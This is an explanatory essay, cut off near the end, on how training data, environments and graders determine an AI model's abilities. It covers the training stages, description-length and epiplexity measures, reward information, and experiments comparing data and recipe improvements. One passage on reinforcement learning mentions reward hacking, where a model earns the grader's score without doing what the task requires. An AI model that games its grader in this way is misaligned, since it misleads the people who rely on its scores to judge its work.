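# Training data, environments and curricula as the specification of what AI models can do

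## What does it mean to say that data and environments specify a model?

Training data, environments and curricula are the parts of an AI training run that determine which skills the finished model has. A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program starts the weights at random values, gives the network examples to predict or tasks to attempt, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have given a better result. After enough repetitions the network can write essays or repair software, although the training program contains no rules for doing either.

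A training run has four kinds of input: code, computing power, data and environments. The code defines the network's design (its architecture), the rule that updates the weights (the optimizer) and the loop that repeats the update. Computing power limits how large the network can be and how many updates it receives. Data are the texts, images or other records that the network learns to predict. Environments are settings in which the model acts, such as a folder of source code with a terminal. They come with tasks, and each task has a grader, a program or model that scores attempts.

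*Specification* here means everything that goes into a training run except the code and the computing power. It includes the curriculum, which is the order and proportions in which the model is given the material and how the difficulty changes during training. Engineers normally use the word for a document that lists what a product must do. No such document exists for most of what a language model can do, and the training material takes its place.

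### One loop, many models

Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* trains a language model in 200 lines of plain Python. The file contains a tokenizer (which splits text into units called tokens), code that calculates how to adjust each weight, a small network in the style of OpenAI's GPT-2, an optimizer, and the loops for training and generating text. "Everything else is just efficiency," Karpathy writes. Production code is far longer because it has to run efficiently on thousands of chips at once, but according to Karpathy the extra lines add speed and scale without changing the algorithm.

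*Karpathy's MicroGPT*, a walkthrough of the program, describes a dataset of 32,000 names, one per line. After training on this list, the program generates new names. The same training loop would produce a model that writes poems if it were given a file of poems, or one that writes code if it were given Python programs. It could also train a model on protein sequences, because biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. The programmer would only have to change the list of permitted characters. A network this small would write very bad poems, though, and a good poetry model or a useful protein model would need a much larger network and far more computing power.

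In symbols, the loop lowers the loss

L(θ) = −E[ log p_θ(next token | preceding tokens) ],

where θ stands for the weights, p_θ is the probability that the model gives to the token that really comes next, and E is the average over text drawn from a dataset D. The formula is identical for names, poems and proteins. Everything that separates the poet from the coder enters through D.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

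Laboratories train a large model in stages. The first and usually longest is pretraining, which turns random weights into a predictor of the next token using a very large corpus, mostly text from the web. To predict well across such a corpus, the network has to learn grammar, facts, styles of writing and some ability to follow an argument. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Given a question, it may well produce three more questions, as might appear on a web page.

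Midtraining keeps the same loss but uses a smaller, more selective data mix, typically with a higher share of mathematics, code and long documents. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example prompts with good answers. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but now it learns to respond to a prompt by answering it.

Reinforcement learning works differently. The model produces its own attempts, called rollouts, and the training loop makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The quantity to raise is

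J(θ) = E[ R(τ) ],

where τ is a rollout that the model generates in an environment and R(τ) is the grader's score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and a second model trained on their judgements serves as the grader. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the grader is usually a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* fits these stages to an image that the researcher Yann LeCun used in 2016: self-supervised learning is the cake, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. The lecture adds that for agents, models that act over many steps, the cherry may no longer be small in computing power. The shift is recent. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the scaling of pretraining in 2020–2023 and the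 turn to reinforcement learning on chains of thought in 2024.

In *The Paradigm* (2025), OpenAI researcher James Betker gives a reason to add reinforcement learning even though the web already contains many examples of competent work. Prediction teaches a model to imitate capable people in the situations those people were in. But the model makes mistakes that those people never made, and the corpus has no examples of how to recover from them. In reinforcement learning, the model encounters its own mistakes and earns reward for recovering from them. *Bluesky Thread* (2025), which summarizes a post by the company Thinking Machines, makes the same point with a chess analogy. Supervised fine-tuning is like watching only a grandmaster, whose positions a novice will never reach, while reinforcement learning is like learning without a coach.

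The order of the stages matters because a model that fails every attempt gets the same score every time and has nothing to learn from. Imitation lifts the pass rate above zero, as *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* notes, and the model can then learn from its own attempts. OpenAI's early history shows what happens without that start. According to *The Second Half*, the company built Gym, World of Bits and Universe to turn games, the web and computers into environments. Its agents mastered the video game Dota but did not come close to general computer use, and skill in one domain did not carry over to another. The essay attributes this to a lack of general knowledge, which language pretraining later supplied.

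### The strong thesis and the weak one

Betker makes the boldest case for data in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023), a short post written after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. He reports that models trained on the same dataset for long enough, with enough weights, converge to the same point, and that large image generators with quite different architectures ended up producing the same images. He concludes that the dataset determines a model's behaviour and that architecture, optimizer and other settings are only means of delivering computing power to it. On this view, which we can call the strong thesis, "ChatGPT" and "Claude" are names of datasets. The post contains no measurements, so its evidence is the testimony of someone well placed to notice such a pattern.

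There is a mathematical reason to expect something like it. The next-token loss splits into two parts:

L(θ) = H(D) + KL(D ‖ p_θ).

H(D) is the unpredictability in the text that no model can remove. The second term measures the gap between the true distribution of the text and the model's, and it is zero only when the two are the same. This minimum doesn't depend on the architecture or the optimizer, so any two models that reached it would assign the same probabilities to text of the kind D contains. Real training runs don't reach it, because training budgets run out first and because a real dataset is a finite sample, so a model that exactly minimized the loss on it would have memorized the sample.

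Image generators offer the closest test. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues gave the same starting noise to diffusion models with different architectures and training procedures, all trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For 10,000 noise samples, they counted how often two models' pictures scored above 0.6 on a measure built to detect copies. The pictures were often nearly identical. Agreement appeared with small datasets, where the models reproduced training images, and returned with large ones, where they made new images. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) likewise found nearly indistinguishable pictures from diffusion models trained independently on the same dataset.

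Zhang and colleagues did not find this agreement in two older families of generators, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders. They infer that those models fail to capture the data's distribution. That may be right, but two generators could produce exactly the same range of pictures and still fail the comparison because they produce a given picture from different noise. The result does show that the near-identity Betker saw depends on the training method as well as the data.

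For language models the best evidence comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They plotted a model's loss on general text against its loss on test questions. As training proceeds, the model moves along a curve of the form

L_test ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test,

where the two E terms are the lowest losses attainable and K and κ are fitted constants. The team then changed one factor at a time and checked whether the new models landed on the old curve, using more than 6,000 saved checkpoints. New pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Replacing Llama, a transformer (the standard architecture, built around a mechanism called attention), with Mamba, which does without attention, barely moved it. The tokenizer mattered a little, and model size, context length and optimizer settings hardly at all. One group of published models strayed from the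 curve for reasons the team could not settle; it suspected a difference in how those models share weights between input and output. The team's base Llama and Mamba models had only about 420 million parameters each, and its checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Llama come from just a few steps of training, so applying the result to frontier models is an extrapolation.

This is weaker than Betker's claim. The curve shows what test performance goes with a given loss on text, but not how much computing power a model needs to reach that loss, which depends a good deal on architecture and optimizer. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) makes a similar distinction between how fast a model learns per step, which depends on the optimizer, and how much it can learn per sample, which does not.

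So the evidence better fits a weak thesis that the specification decides what there is to learn, while code and computing power decide how well a model learns it. Betker's wording allows for this, since "enough weights" and "long enough" are conditions on the code and the budget. The two roles do overlap. A small model trained briefly on the web will learn common phrases but miss the rare pages of research mathematics, which a larger model might learn from the same corpus. Here more computing power changes what the model can do. A laboratory could also achieve this by raising the share of mathematics in the training data, which is one reason better data can be mistaken for better model design.

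In reinforcement learning, the specification determines the model even less fully. Any behaviour that always satisfies the grader reaches the maximum of J, and there may be many such behaviours, including some that earn the score without doing what the task was meant to require (reward hacking). Which one a training run finds depends on where the model started and how it explored. Betker's 2025 essay no longer attributes everything to the dataset. He sees two obstacles to systems that can do any task of interest, one in environments (letting models interact with the world faithfully enough) and one in graders (measuring reliably whether they succeeded).

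### The internet as the missing half of the story

In July 2025, Kevin Lu, who had worked on reinforcement learning and synthetic data at OpenAI, applied the weak thesis to the history of language models. He argued that the internet, not the transformer, made it possible to scale them, and that reinforcement learning still lacks a comparably broad source of data.

The first half of the argument is that without the transformer, researchers would have found something else that could learn from the web. Some evidence supports this. Hazy Research's *Is AI Rare or Everywhere?* (2023) reported that Hyena, an architecture without attention, could succeed on language. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* describes researchers who spent about a year adjusting an alternative to a transformer and only matched the transformer on the same data. The essay also explains the field's progress by new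 sources for models to learn from. Image recognition took off with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Transformers opened up the text of the web, RLHF added human judgements, and reasoning models added verifiers such as calculators and compilers.

Both comparisons came after the transformer had shown what to aim for, so they are imperfect evidence about what would have happened without it. An architecture also has to suit the hardware. Older recurrent networks processed text one token at a time during training, which left much of a parallel chip idle and made it hard to train them on a web-sized corpus. Lu's claim is strongest as a statement about scarcity, since several architectures could have worked but no one has identified an alternative to the internet as a source of data.

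The second half is harder to dispute. People wrote the web for their own reasons, on nearly every subject and at every level of difficulty, and pretraining could use it almost unchanged. People don't leave behind interactive tasks with reliable graders in the same way. Morris (2025), in *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs*, calls scaling up many separate environments at once messy and complicated. He proposes using the web again, by having models reason before predicting the next token and rewarding them when they predict it correctly. That would supply an enormous number of gradable problems, but models would still be rewarded for predicting text such as a bug report, not for fixing the bug it describes.

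### Why the specification is hidden

Reading all of a laboratory's training code would reveal little about what the model can do. In microgpt, the names used for training are in a separate text file, and the training loop would be the same if that file contained recipes. Laboratories rarely publish their training data, or the environments and graders they use later in training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could vary the pretraining data in their experiments because corpora such as C4 and The Pile are public, but outsiders cannot do the same with the private data mixture behind a commercial model.

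Publication would not fully solve the problem, because much of the specification never existed as a list of requirements. Builders of expert systems, older AI programs that encoded a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules, had to write down what they wanted. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that whatever doctors could not put into words was left out. Saba, in *Did We Just Replace the ‘Knowledge Bottleneck’ With a ‘Data Bottleneck’?*, describes such systems as brittle and endlessly in need of carefully crafted rules. AI companies stopped writing rules and supplied a learning algorithm instead, which Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares to what evolution did.

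Models now learn unspoken knowledge from their training data, along with a great deal that nobody asked for. Betker gives the example of image models, which learn what a dog looks like but also pick up from their training pictures which photographs people tend to take, though no engineer set that as a goal. Graders look more like traditional requirements, since somebody has to decide what counts as success, but a test suite used to grade a program checks certain outputs and leaves the rest unspecified. With both data and graders, a laboratory finds out much of what it has specified by testing the finished model.

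## Can the complexity that sits in data be measured in bits?

The description length of an object x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity K(x), is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A million zeros have a very short description because a one-line loop can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results. Switching to another programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits, because a translator between two languages is a program of fixed length.

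With this definition, the claim that data hold most of a model's detail becomes an inequality. Suppose we put the training code, a compressed copy of the data D and the random seed (the number that fixes every random choice in the run) into one file. We add a small wrapper that unpacks the data, runs the training and prints the finished weights θ. The file is now a program that prints θ, so the shortest such program can't be longer:

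K(θ) ≤ |code| + K(D) + |seed| + c,

where c is the length of the wrapper. If the run includes reinforcement learning, the files and graders of the environments count as part of D. The argument also needs training to be exactly repeatable. Chips that add numbers in a varying order produce slightly different rounding errors each time, and the file would have to record those too.

So a few kilobytes of code can produce weights that have no short description, as long as the data have no short description either. If the shortest description of a model's weights takes gigabytes, nearly all of that information must come from the data.

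Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that every formal system has a limit above which it can't prove a lower bound on the description length of any particular string, even though nearly all long strings exceed that limit. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. Researchers can therefore establish an upper bound on a model's complexity by finding a short description of it, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

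The inequality also doesn't show that every bit of the data matters. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more. A gigabyte of random noise therefore has a description length of about a gigabyte, but a model trained on it can learn only that each new bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The weights may still end up hard to compress, because every update depends on the noise, so a long description of either the data or the weights is not evidence of skill.

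### Prequential coding

A language model can compress its own training data. The technique is prequential (predictive sequential) coding, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces to work by Dawid in 1984 and Rissanen in 1978. Imagine a sender who has the data and a receiver who has only the training program, including the seed. Both start with the same untrained model. For each token:

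1. The sender encodes the token using the probability p that the current model gives it, at a cost of −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/4 costs 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1024 costs 10.
2. The receiver, who has the same model and so the same probabilities, decodes the token.
3. Both train their copies on that token, which keeps the copies identical.

The total length is

L = |code| + Σᵢ −log₂ p_θᵢ(xᵢ | earlier tokens),

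where θᵢ stands for the weights just before the model trains on token xᵢ. The second term is the sum of the model's prediction losses, or the area under its training loss curve. Each token has to count before the model has trained on it, so only the first pass through the data enters the sum. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that this total, with the learning algorithm included, is an upper bound on K(D).

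The sender never transmits any weights, so a model with billions of parameters can still give a short code if it learns quickly. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier demonstrated this in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Sender and receiver both have the images, so the sender transmits only the labels. If all ten digits were treated as equally likely, the 60,000 labels would take about 199,000 bits. Their best prequential code took 4,100 bits, about 2% as many, with a network that classified 99.5% of the test images correctly.

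### A trillion tokens of text

The same sum for a large language model needs its loss at every point in training. A scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of many training runs, can stand in for a real loss curve. Finzi and colleagues list constants for the Chinchilla law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

loss = 1.69 + (4.91×10⁷ / N)^0.339 + (1.49×10⁹ / D)^0.285,

where N is the number of parameters and D here is the number of training tokens. The loss comes out in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits.

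For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, the formula gives a final loss of about 1.93 nats, or 2.8 bits, per token. Adding up the losses over the whole run gives about 2.9 trillion bits, or 360 gigabytes. At roughly four bytes per token, the original text takes up 4 terabytes, so the model has compressed it about elevenfold. Even a megabyte of training code would be less than 0.001% of the total.

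The 360-gigabyte package gives an upper bound on the complexity of the data as a whole, but not a useful one for the model. The 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, take up only 140 gigabytes. The package is larger because it also reproduces every word of the training text.

A common method is to subtract the compressed size the text would have if the receiver had the finished model from the start, which separates what the model has learned from the unpredictability that remains after training. A trillion tokens at the final loss compress to about 348 gigabytes, which leaves roughly 11 gigabytes. This remainder is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses it to estimate the description length of the final model. By this estimate, the model has learned about 3% of the compressed data, and the other 97% is unpredictability.

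We shouldn't take the 11 gigabytes too literally. The formula gives the same figure for a model of any size, since the term for N stays constant during the run and cancels in the subtraction. Also, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge, both quantities in the subtraction are upper bounds on description lengths, so their difference isn't a bound on the true difference.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, try to justify the subtraction more rigorously. They observe that every bit of a prequential code encodes the data and none encodes the parameters, even though the receiver ends up with both. They prove that the difference bounds the description length of the trained parameters, on average, when the model fits its training labels almost perfectly. In their experiments on image classifiers, the difference also had correlations above 0.9 with the gap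 between training and test performance. But the theorem doesn't cover the case we have just worked through, because a language model with a loss of 1.93 nats per token is far from a perfect fit.

### How many bits a reward carries

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own training material, and what arrives from outside is mainly the grader's verdict. Suppose a receiver already has the starting weights, the training code, the seed, the tasks and the environments, but not the graders. The receiver can regenerate the first batch of rollouts exactly. To carry out the update, the receiver also needs to know which rollouts passed. If a share p of them pass, the best code for the verdicts takes on average

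H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per rollout. With the verdicts in hand, the receiver can make the same update, generate the next batch and carry on to the end. So the verdicts put a ceiling on what training has added to the description length of the model, given everything the receiver had at the start.

H(p) is highest at a pass rate of 50%, where each verdict carries 1 bit. At 2% it is about 0.14 bits, because nearly every verdict is a predictable failure.

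Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 tasks, samples 64 rollouts for each and goes through the set five times. That makes 32 million rollouts and at most 32 million bits, or 4 megabytes. If the pass rate stayed at 2%, the maximum would be under 0.6 megabytes. With rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, the model would have to generate 320 billion tokens. The rough estimate for pretraining on a trillion tokens was 11 gigabytes, almost three thousand times the 4-megabyte maximum.

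It would be wrong to conclude that reinforcement learning can only make tiny changes to what a model can do. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) has a small theorem that helps to explain why. Choosing one of N finished training runs conveys at most log₂ N bits about the grader, so a choice among eight runs conveys at most three. But a single bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. In the same way, a pretrained model may already contain both a sound way of solving equations and several unsound ones, and a handful of verdicts could settle which it uses. (Whether reinforcement learning does more than this kind of selection is a separate question.)

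The ceiling also assumes that the receiver already has the tasks and environments. When a model runs a program, the error message it gets back can contain hundreds of bits that never appear in the reward, and the update depends on what the model did after reading it. If the environment is a self-contained program, those bits are already in its files. If the environment connects to the live web or to a human user, the bits are new, and the receiver would need a copy of them. Graders that return a written critique or a score for each step can also convey much more than one bit.

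### AlphaZero

Even with all of this included, a short specification can produce a highly skilled model. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Finzi and colleagues note that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the learning algorithm is also a short program, yet the trained network has tens of millions of parameters and plays at a superhuman level.

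We can count the information in AlphaZero's rewards in two ways. The first treats each result as a message from outside. A game can end in a win, a draw or a loss, so its result conveys up to log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits, and the maximum total grows with every game. The second counts only what a receiver who already has the rules would still need to be sent. Because the rules determine who has won, the receiver can work out every result, and the results add no bits however many games AlphaZero plays.

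The inequality at the start of this section implies that AlphaZero's weights have a very small description length. The shortest program that prints them may be little more than the rules, the algorithm and the seed. This is not very helpful, because description length ignores running time, and that program takes thousands of hours to run on specialized chips. Minimax, an even shorter program, plays chess perfectly by searching every possible continuation, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the board.

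AlphaZero is therefore a counterexample to the idea that complex skill requires a large stock of data. Its specification was tiny, and computation worked out the consequences. This was possible because the rules of chess exactly simulate everything that matters in chess. But no short set of rules that anyone could run would produce most of what a language model learns, such as the vocabulary of Portuguese or the side effects of a drug. Finzi and colleagues allow that a simulation of basic physics might generate such facts in principle, but the computation would be so large that in practice the complexity has to come from data.

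### Information for a learner with limited computation

*Epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity, is an attempt by Finzi and colleagues to build computing time into the definition. Take a source of data X and consider only programs that can assign probabilities to X, and generate samples like it, within a time limit T. Among these, find the program P* that minimizes

|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ],

the length of the program plus the average cost of encoding the data with its help. The length |P*| is the epiplexity of X, the structure that a learner with this much time can extract. The encoding cost that remains is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to such a learner.

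Random bits have epiplexity close to zero, because the best program for them is a very short one that gives every string the same probability. All their information counts as entropy. A string that just repeats 01 has low epiplexity and low entropy.

The definition differs most from Kolmogorov complexity on pseudorandom numbers. A short program generates these from a short seed, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, but no fast program can tell them from real noise. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a learner with limited time, pseudorandom numbers have almost the maximum entropy and almost no structure. In classical information theory, running a fixed program on data can't add more information than the length of the program. For a time-limited learner it can, so in theory synthetic data could teach a model something new.

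Useful structure can appear in the same way, as an experiment with cellular automata illustrates. These are rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the next colour for each of the eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify it completely. Researchers trained language models to predict, from a starting row of 64 cells, the row 48 steps later.

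| Rule | What happened to the loss | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | fell quickly, then levelled off | low | low |
| 30 | made no progress | low | high |
| 54 | kept falling slowly | high | medium |

All three generating programs are equally short and ran for the same number of steps. Only rule 54 produced much for a model to learn, because its patterns contain recurring shapes that move and collide in partly predictable ways.

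More computation doesn't always reveal more structure. In a second experiment with rule 54, over 64 steps, some models had to write out intermediate rows before answering. Above a certain computing budget, these models suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably learned to apply the simple rule step by step and no longer needed a catalogue of shapes. Minimax in chess is roughly similar, since with enough computation it can follow a simple procedure without the learned patterns that AlphaZero uses. With natural data, the team expects a larger budget to reveal more structure at any realistic scale.

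### Does epiplexity predict anything?

No one can search through all programs, so researchers have to estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simplest estimate is the area above the final loss, which has the weaknesses already described. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a more rigorous method, but the paper shares several authors with the epiplexity work, so it isn't an independent test.

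In requential coding, a student model proposes samples of text from its own distribution, and a teacher model, which trains on real data, picks one for the student to train on. The receiver can regenerate all the proposals from a shared seed, so the sender transmits only the number of the chosen sample. This costs roughly

KL(teacher ‖ student)

bits, the divergence between the two models' predictions. When they agree, the cost is almost nothing, however unpredictable the text is. The code therefore avoids most of the cost of randomness that took up 97% of the prequential total.

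In tests on models with 100 million parameters and two billion training tokens, the code length per token was between a tenth and a hundredth of that under prequential coding. Qiu and colleagues found code lengths near 1 bit per parameter for language models with the usual balance of size and data for their computing budget. Larger models also reached a given loss with shorter codes than small ones, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much a model has absorbed.

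The team then trained models on five billion tokens of several kinds of data. Random strings and trivially repetitive strings gave very short codes, images gave longer ones, and text gave the longest. A prequential code can't distinguish random strings from text in this way, because it is long for both. But the method describes the student, not the model that trained on real data, and the code keeps growing even when the student forgets something it learned earlier.

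A useful measure must at least rank text above noise. A harder test is whether data with more epiplexity make a model better at other tasks. Finzi and colleagues tried this with chess games recorded in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the position first. Working out the final position from the moves is straightforward, but predicting the moves that led to a position is harder and should require a better grasp of the board. The position-first format gave higher loss and higher epiplexity.

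After further training on 50,000 examples, models from both formats did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the position-first model was considerably more accurate at judging which side stood better. The two models were trained on the same games in a different order, and the one with the worse training loss transferred better on one of the two tasks. This supports the theory, though only in small models, and the team warns that structure may be irrelevant to any particular task.

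The evidence from language models is weaker. An earlier project trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens using Adaptive Data Optimization, which favours types of text on which the loss is falling fastest. These models did better on later tests than models trained on the ordinary mixture, and Finzi and colleagues calculate that the selected data also had higher epiplexity. But they estimated epiplexity from the area between the loss curve and the final loss, and choosing data on which the loss falls quickly tends to enlarge that area, so the selection method itself partly explains the higher epiplexity.

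Slow learning causes a related problem. A badly tuned run that takes longer to reach the same final loss as a good one has a larger area between its loss curve and that final loss, although its model has learned nothing extra. Finzi and colleagues reduce this error, but don't remove it, by searching for the settings that give the shortest total description. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* states that its measure of absorbed information depends on the learning algorithm and isn't a measure of meaning.

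The format of the data also affects the estimate. With the published constants for image data, the formula that gave 11 gigabytes for a trillion tokens of text gives about 0.6 gigabytes for small images stored pixel by pixel. It gives about 1.7 gigabytes for images of the same resolution stored as learned visual codes, which summarize patches of a picture. Both figures are well below the one for text, which fits the experience that training on text transfers more widely than training on images. But re-encoding the images nearly triples the estimate, so a figure in bits means little without the encoding, the learner and the computing budget behind it.

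## How much pretraining progress came from data rather than model design?

Laboratories usually compare two datasets by training a model on each with the same amount of computing power and testing which model does better. Open-source developers have improved both their datasets and their model designs since 2019, and researchers who study AI progress have often counted both kinds of improvement as "algorithmic progress". A small experiment from 2026 suggests that data accounts for at least half of that progress, but it is much less clear whether this is true of the largest models.

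### From a web crawl to a corpus

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A raw crawl is full of menus, spam and copies of the same page, so engineers process it in several steps. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much text remains at different points in a widely used open pipeline called DCLM:

1. An extraction program strips the HTML code from each page and keeps the text. For pages collected before 2023, this gives a pool of 240 trillion tokens.
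2. Simple rules remove documents that look useless. A filter that keeps only English leaves 28.2% of the pool. A filter against repeated lines and phrases leaves 45.3%, and one that requires at least two common English words, such as "the" or "with", leaves 50.4%. Together with several similar rules, these filters leave 13%.
3. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies of documents.
4. A classifier, a small model that has learned from examples to recognize good documents, scores the rest, and engineers keep only those with high scores. After this step, 2.1% of the pool is left.

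Someone has to choose the examples of good documents for the last step, and that choice shapes what the model learns. If the examples look like textbooks, the corpus will contain more explanations and fewer arguments about football.

*DataComp-LM*, the 2024 project behind this pipeline, used the finished corpus to train a model that scored about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B on average across 53 language tasks, with 6.6 times less training compute. But the two training runs differed in more than their data, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to the filters.

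### Mixing sources and midtraining

Engineers combine web text with code, academic papers and encyclopedias, and decide how much of the training each source makes up. Small sources run out quickly. If a source has U unique tokens and supplies T tokens of the training, the run goes through it R = T/U times. GPT-3's training run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but didn't cover all of its Common Crawl text.

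In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how this repetition affects the rest of the mix. They mixed unrepeated web text with either code or academic papers repeated up to 32 times. Repetition made the models worse at predicting new text of the repeated kind, but it made them worse at predicting web text only when the repeated source took up about half of the training or more. Repeating academic papers did less harm when they were a small part of the mix, but this was not true of code. Jha and colleagues suggest that web text resembles academic prose closely enough to keep the model from memorizing the papers.

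The data mix also changes when a run moves on to midtraining, which uses more selective data. The two models in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) first went through 570 billion tokens of original, high-quality web text four times. The second stage drew on a pool of 1.26 trillion tokens, of which 27.8% was text in the style of instructions and answers, 20.7% was code and 10.0% was mathematics. Much of the rest was synthetic, and only 2% was original web text.

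This schedule changes the content and the order of the data at the same time, so we can't tell from the quality of the final models whether order matters. A proper test would train two models on the same tokens, one with the selective mix at the end and the other with it spread evenly through the run. The result is hard to predict. A model may forget some of what it learned early, which favours putting the most valuable text last. But engineers usually reduce the size of the weight updates towards the end of training, so each late document has less effect.

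### Compute multipliers and Millidge's argument

A compute multiplier measures how much less training computation an improved method needs to match an older one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function f(C), where the new method needs C / f(C) operations to reach the performance the old method reaches with C. With a multiplier of 3, a laboratory could match its previous model with a third of the computation.

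The multiplier depends on C because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which a design saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵.

Early estimates didn't separate data from model design. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models* used the performance, size and date of 231 language models to estimate how much less computation developers needed each year to reach the same performance. Its central estimate was that the computation needed fell by a factor of about 3 a year. Other estimates were similar, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement is misleading. One of the matching figures is for the cost of running a finished model, which developers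 can cut by training a small model on the outputs of a large one.

In August 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that most of this "algorithmic progress" was data progress. Forecasters had divided AI progress into computing power and algorithms, counting everything other than computing power as algorithms. Millidge proposed treating data as a third category. He could think of few changes to algorithms that had made a large difference. Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, yet it performs far better. Millidge attributed most of the difference to training data much closer to the tasks on which people judge models. He also pointed to AI companies' spending on data, with two suppliers, Surge AI and Scale AI, each taking in around a billion dollars a year.

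The Qwen3 comparison is suggestive, but Qwen3 was also trained on more text, which takes more computation. Millidge acknowledged that he had no detailed evidence and proposed an experiment. A laboratory could take model designs from 2022 and 2025, train each on data from each year with the same amount of computation, and see whether the newer design or the newer data helped more. He expected the data to help more.

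Epoch AI, in a 2026 review for its Gradient Updates newsletter, considers Millidge's case the best argument for data and adds a comparison between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. If developers had become ten times more efficient every year, as some estimates suggest, efficiency would have improved about a millionfold between the two. The models have different attention mechanisms, and DeepSeek-V3 activates only some of its weights for each token, but it is hard to see how such changes could account for an improvement that large.

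### The experiment

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment much like the one Millidge had proposed. They chose a state-of-the-art open model recipe and public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe includes the architecture, the optimizer, the initial weights and settings such as the learning rate. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Ultra-FineWeb's builders filtered a crawl of the whole web, using a classifier trained to predict which documents would improve a model.

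Patel and Han then trained models with combinations of recipes and corpora, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. They compared the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly made up of multiple-choice questions. They couldn't compare losses directly, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its training data. Benchmark scores are noisier than losses, so they repeated runs with different random seeds.

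| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Multiplier per year | Multiplier over six years | Base-10 logarithm of the six-year figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus only | 1.51 | 12.0 | 1.08 |
| Model recipe only | 1.24 | 3.7 | 0.57 |
| Both, if the gains simply multiplied | 1.88 | 44 | 1.65 |
| Both, as measured | 1.57 | about 15 | 1.18 |

At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, the better corpora saved 3.24 times as much computation as the better recipes. This ratio slightly exaggerates the difference because the savings are multipliers, which compound. On a logarithmic scale, where they add, the two separate gains total 1.65, about two thirds of it from data.

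### Why the gains don't multiply

A saving of 12 from data and one of 3.7 from the model ought to give a saving of 44 if neither affected the other. Patel and Han measured about 15. They also report that the gains are mostly independent, since a simple additive formula explains 88% of the variation in scores:

score ≈ constant + effect of the recipe + effect of the corpus.

These findings look contradictory, but there are two ways to reconcile them.

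A formula can explain most of the variation in a table and still be wrong about the most important entry. Suppose, for simplicity, that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of computation. The old recipe on the old corpus then has a gain of 0, the new recipe alone 0.57, the new corpus alone 1.08 and the combination 1.18. An additive formula fitted to these four numbers explains 94% of their variation. Yet the combined saving in computation is only a third of what we would get by multiplying the two separate savings. So 88% is compatible with a good deal of overlap between the two kinds of improvement.

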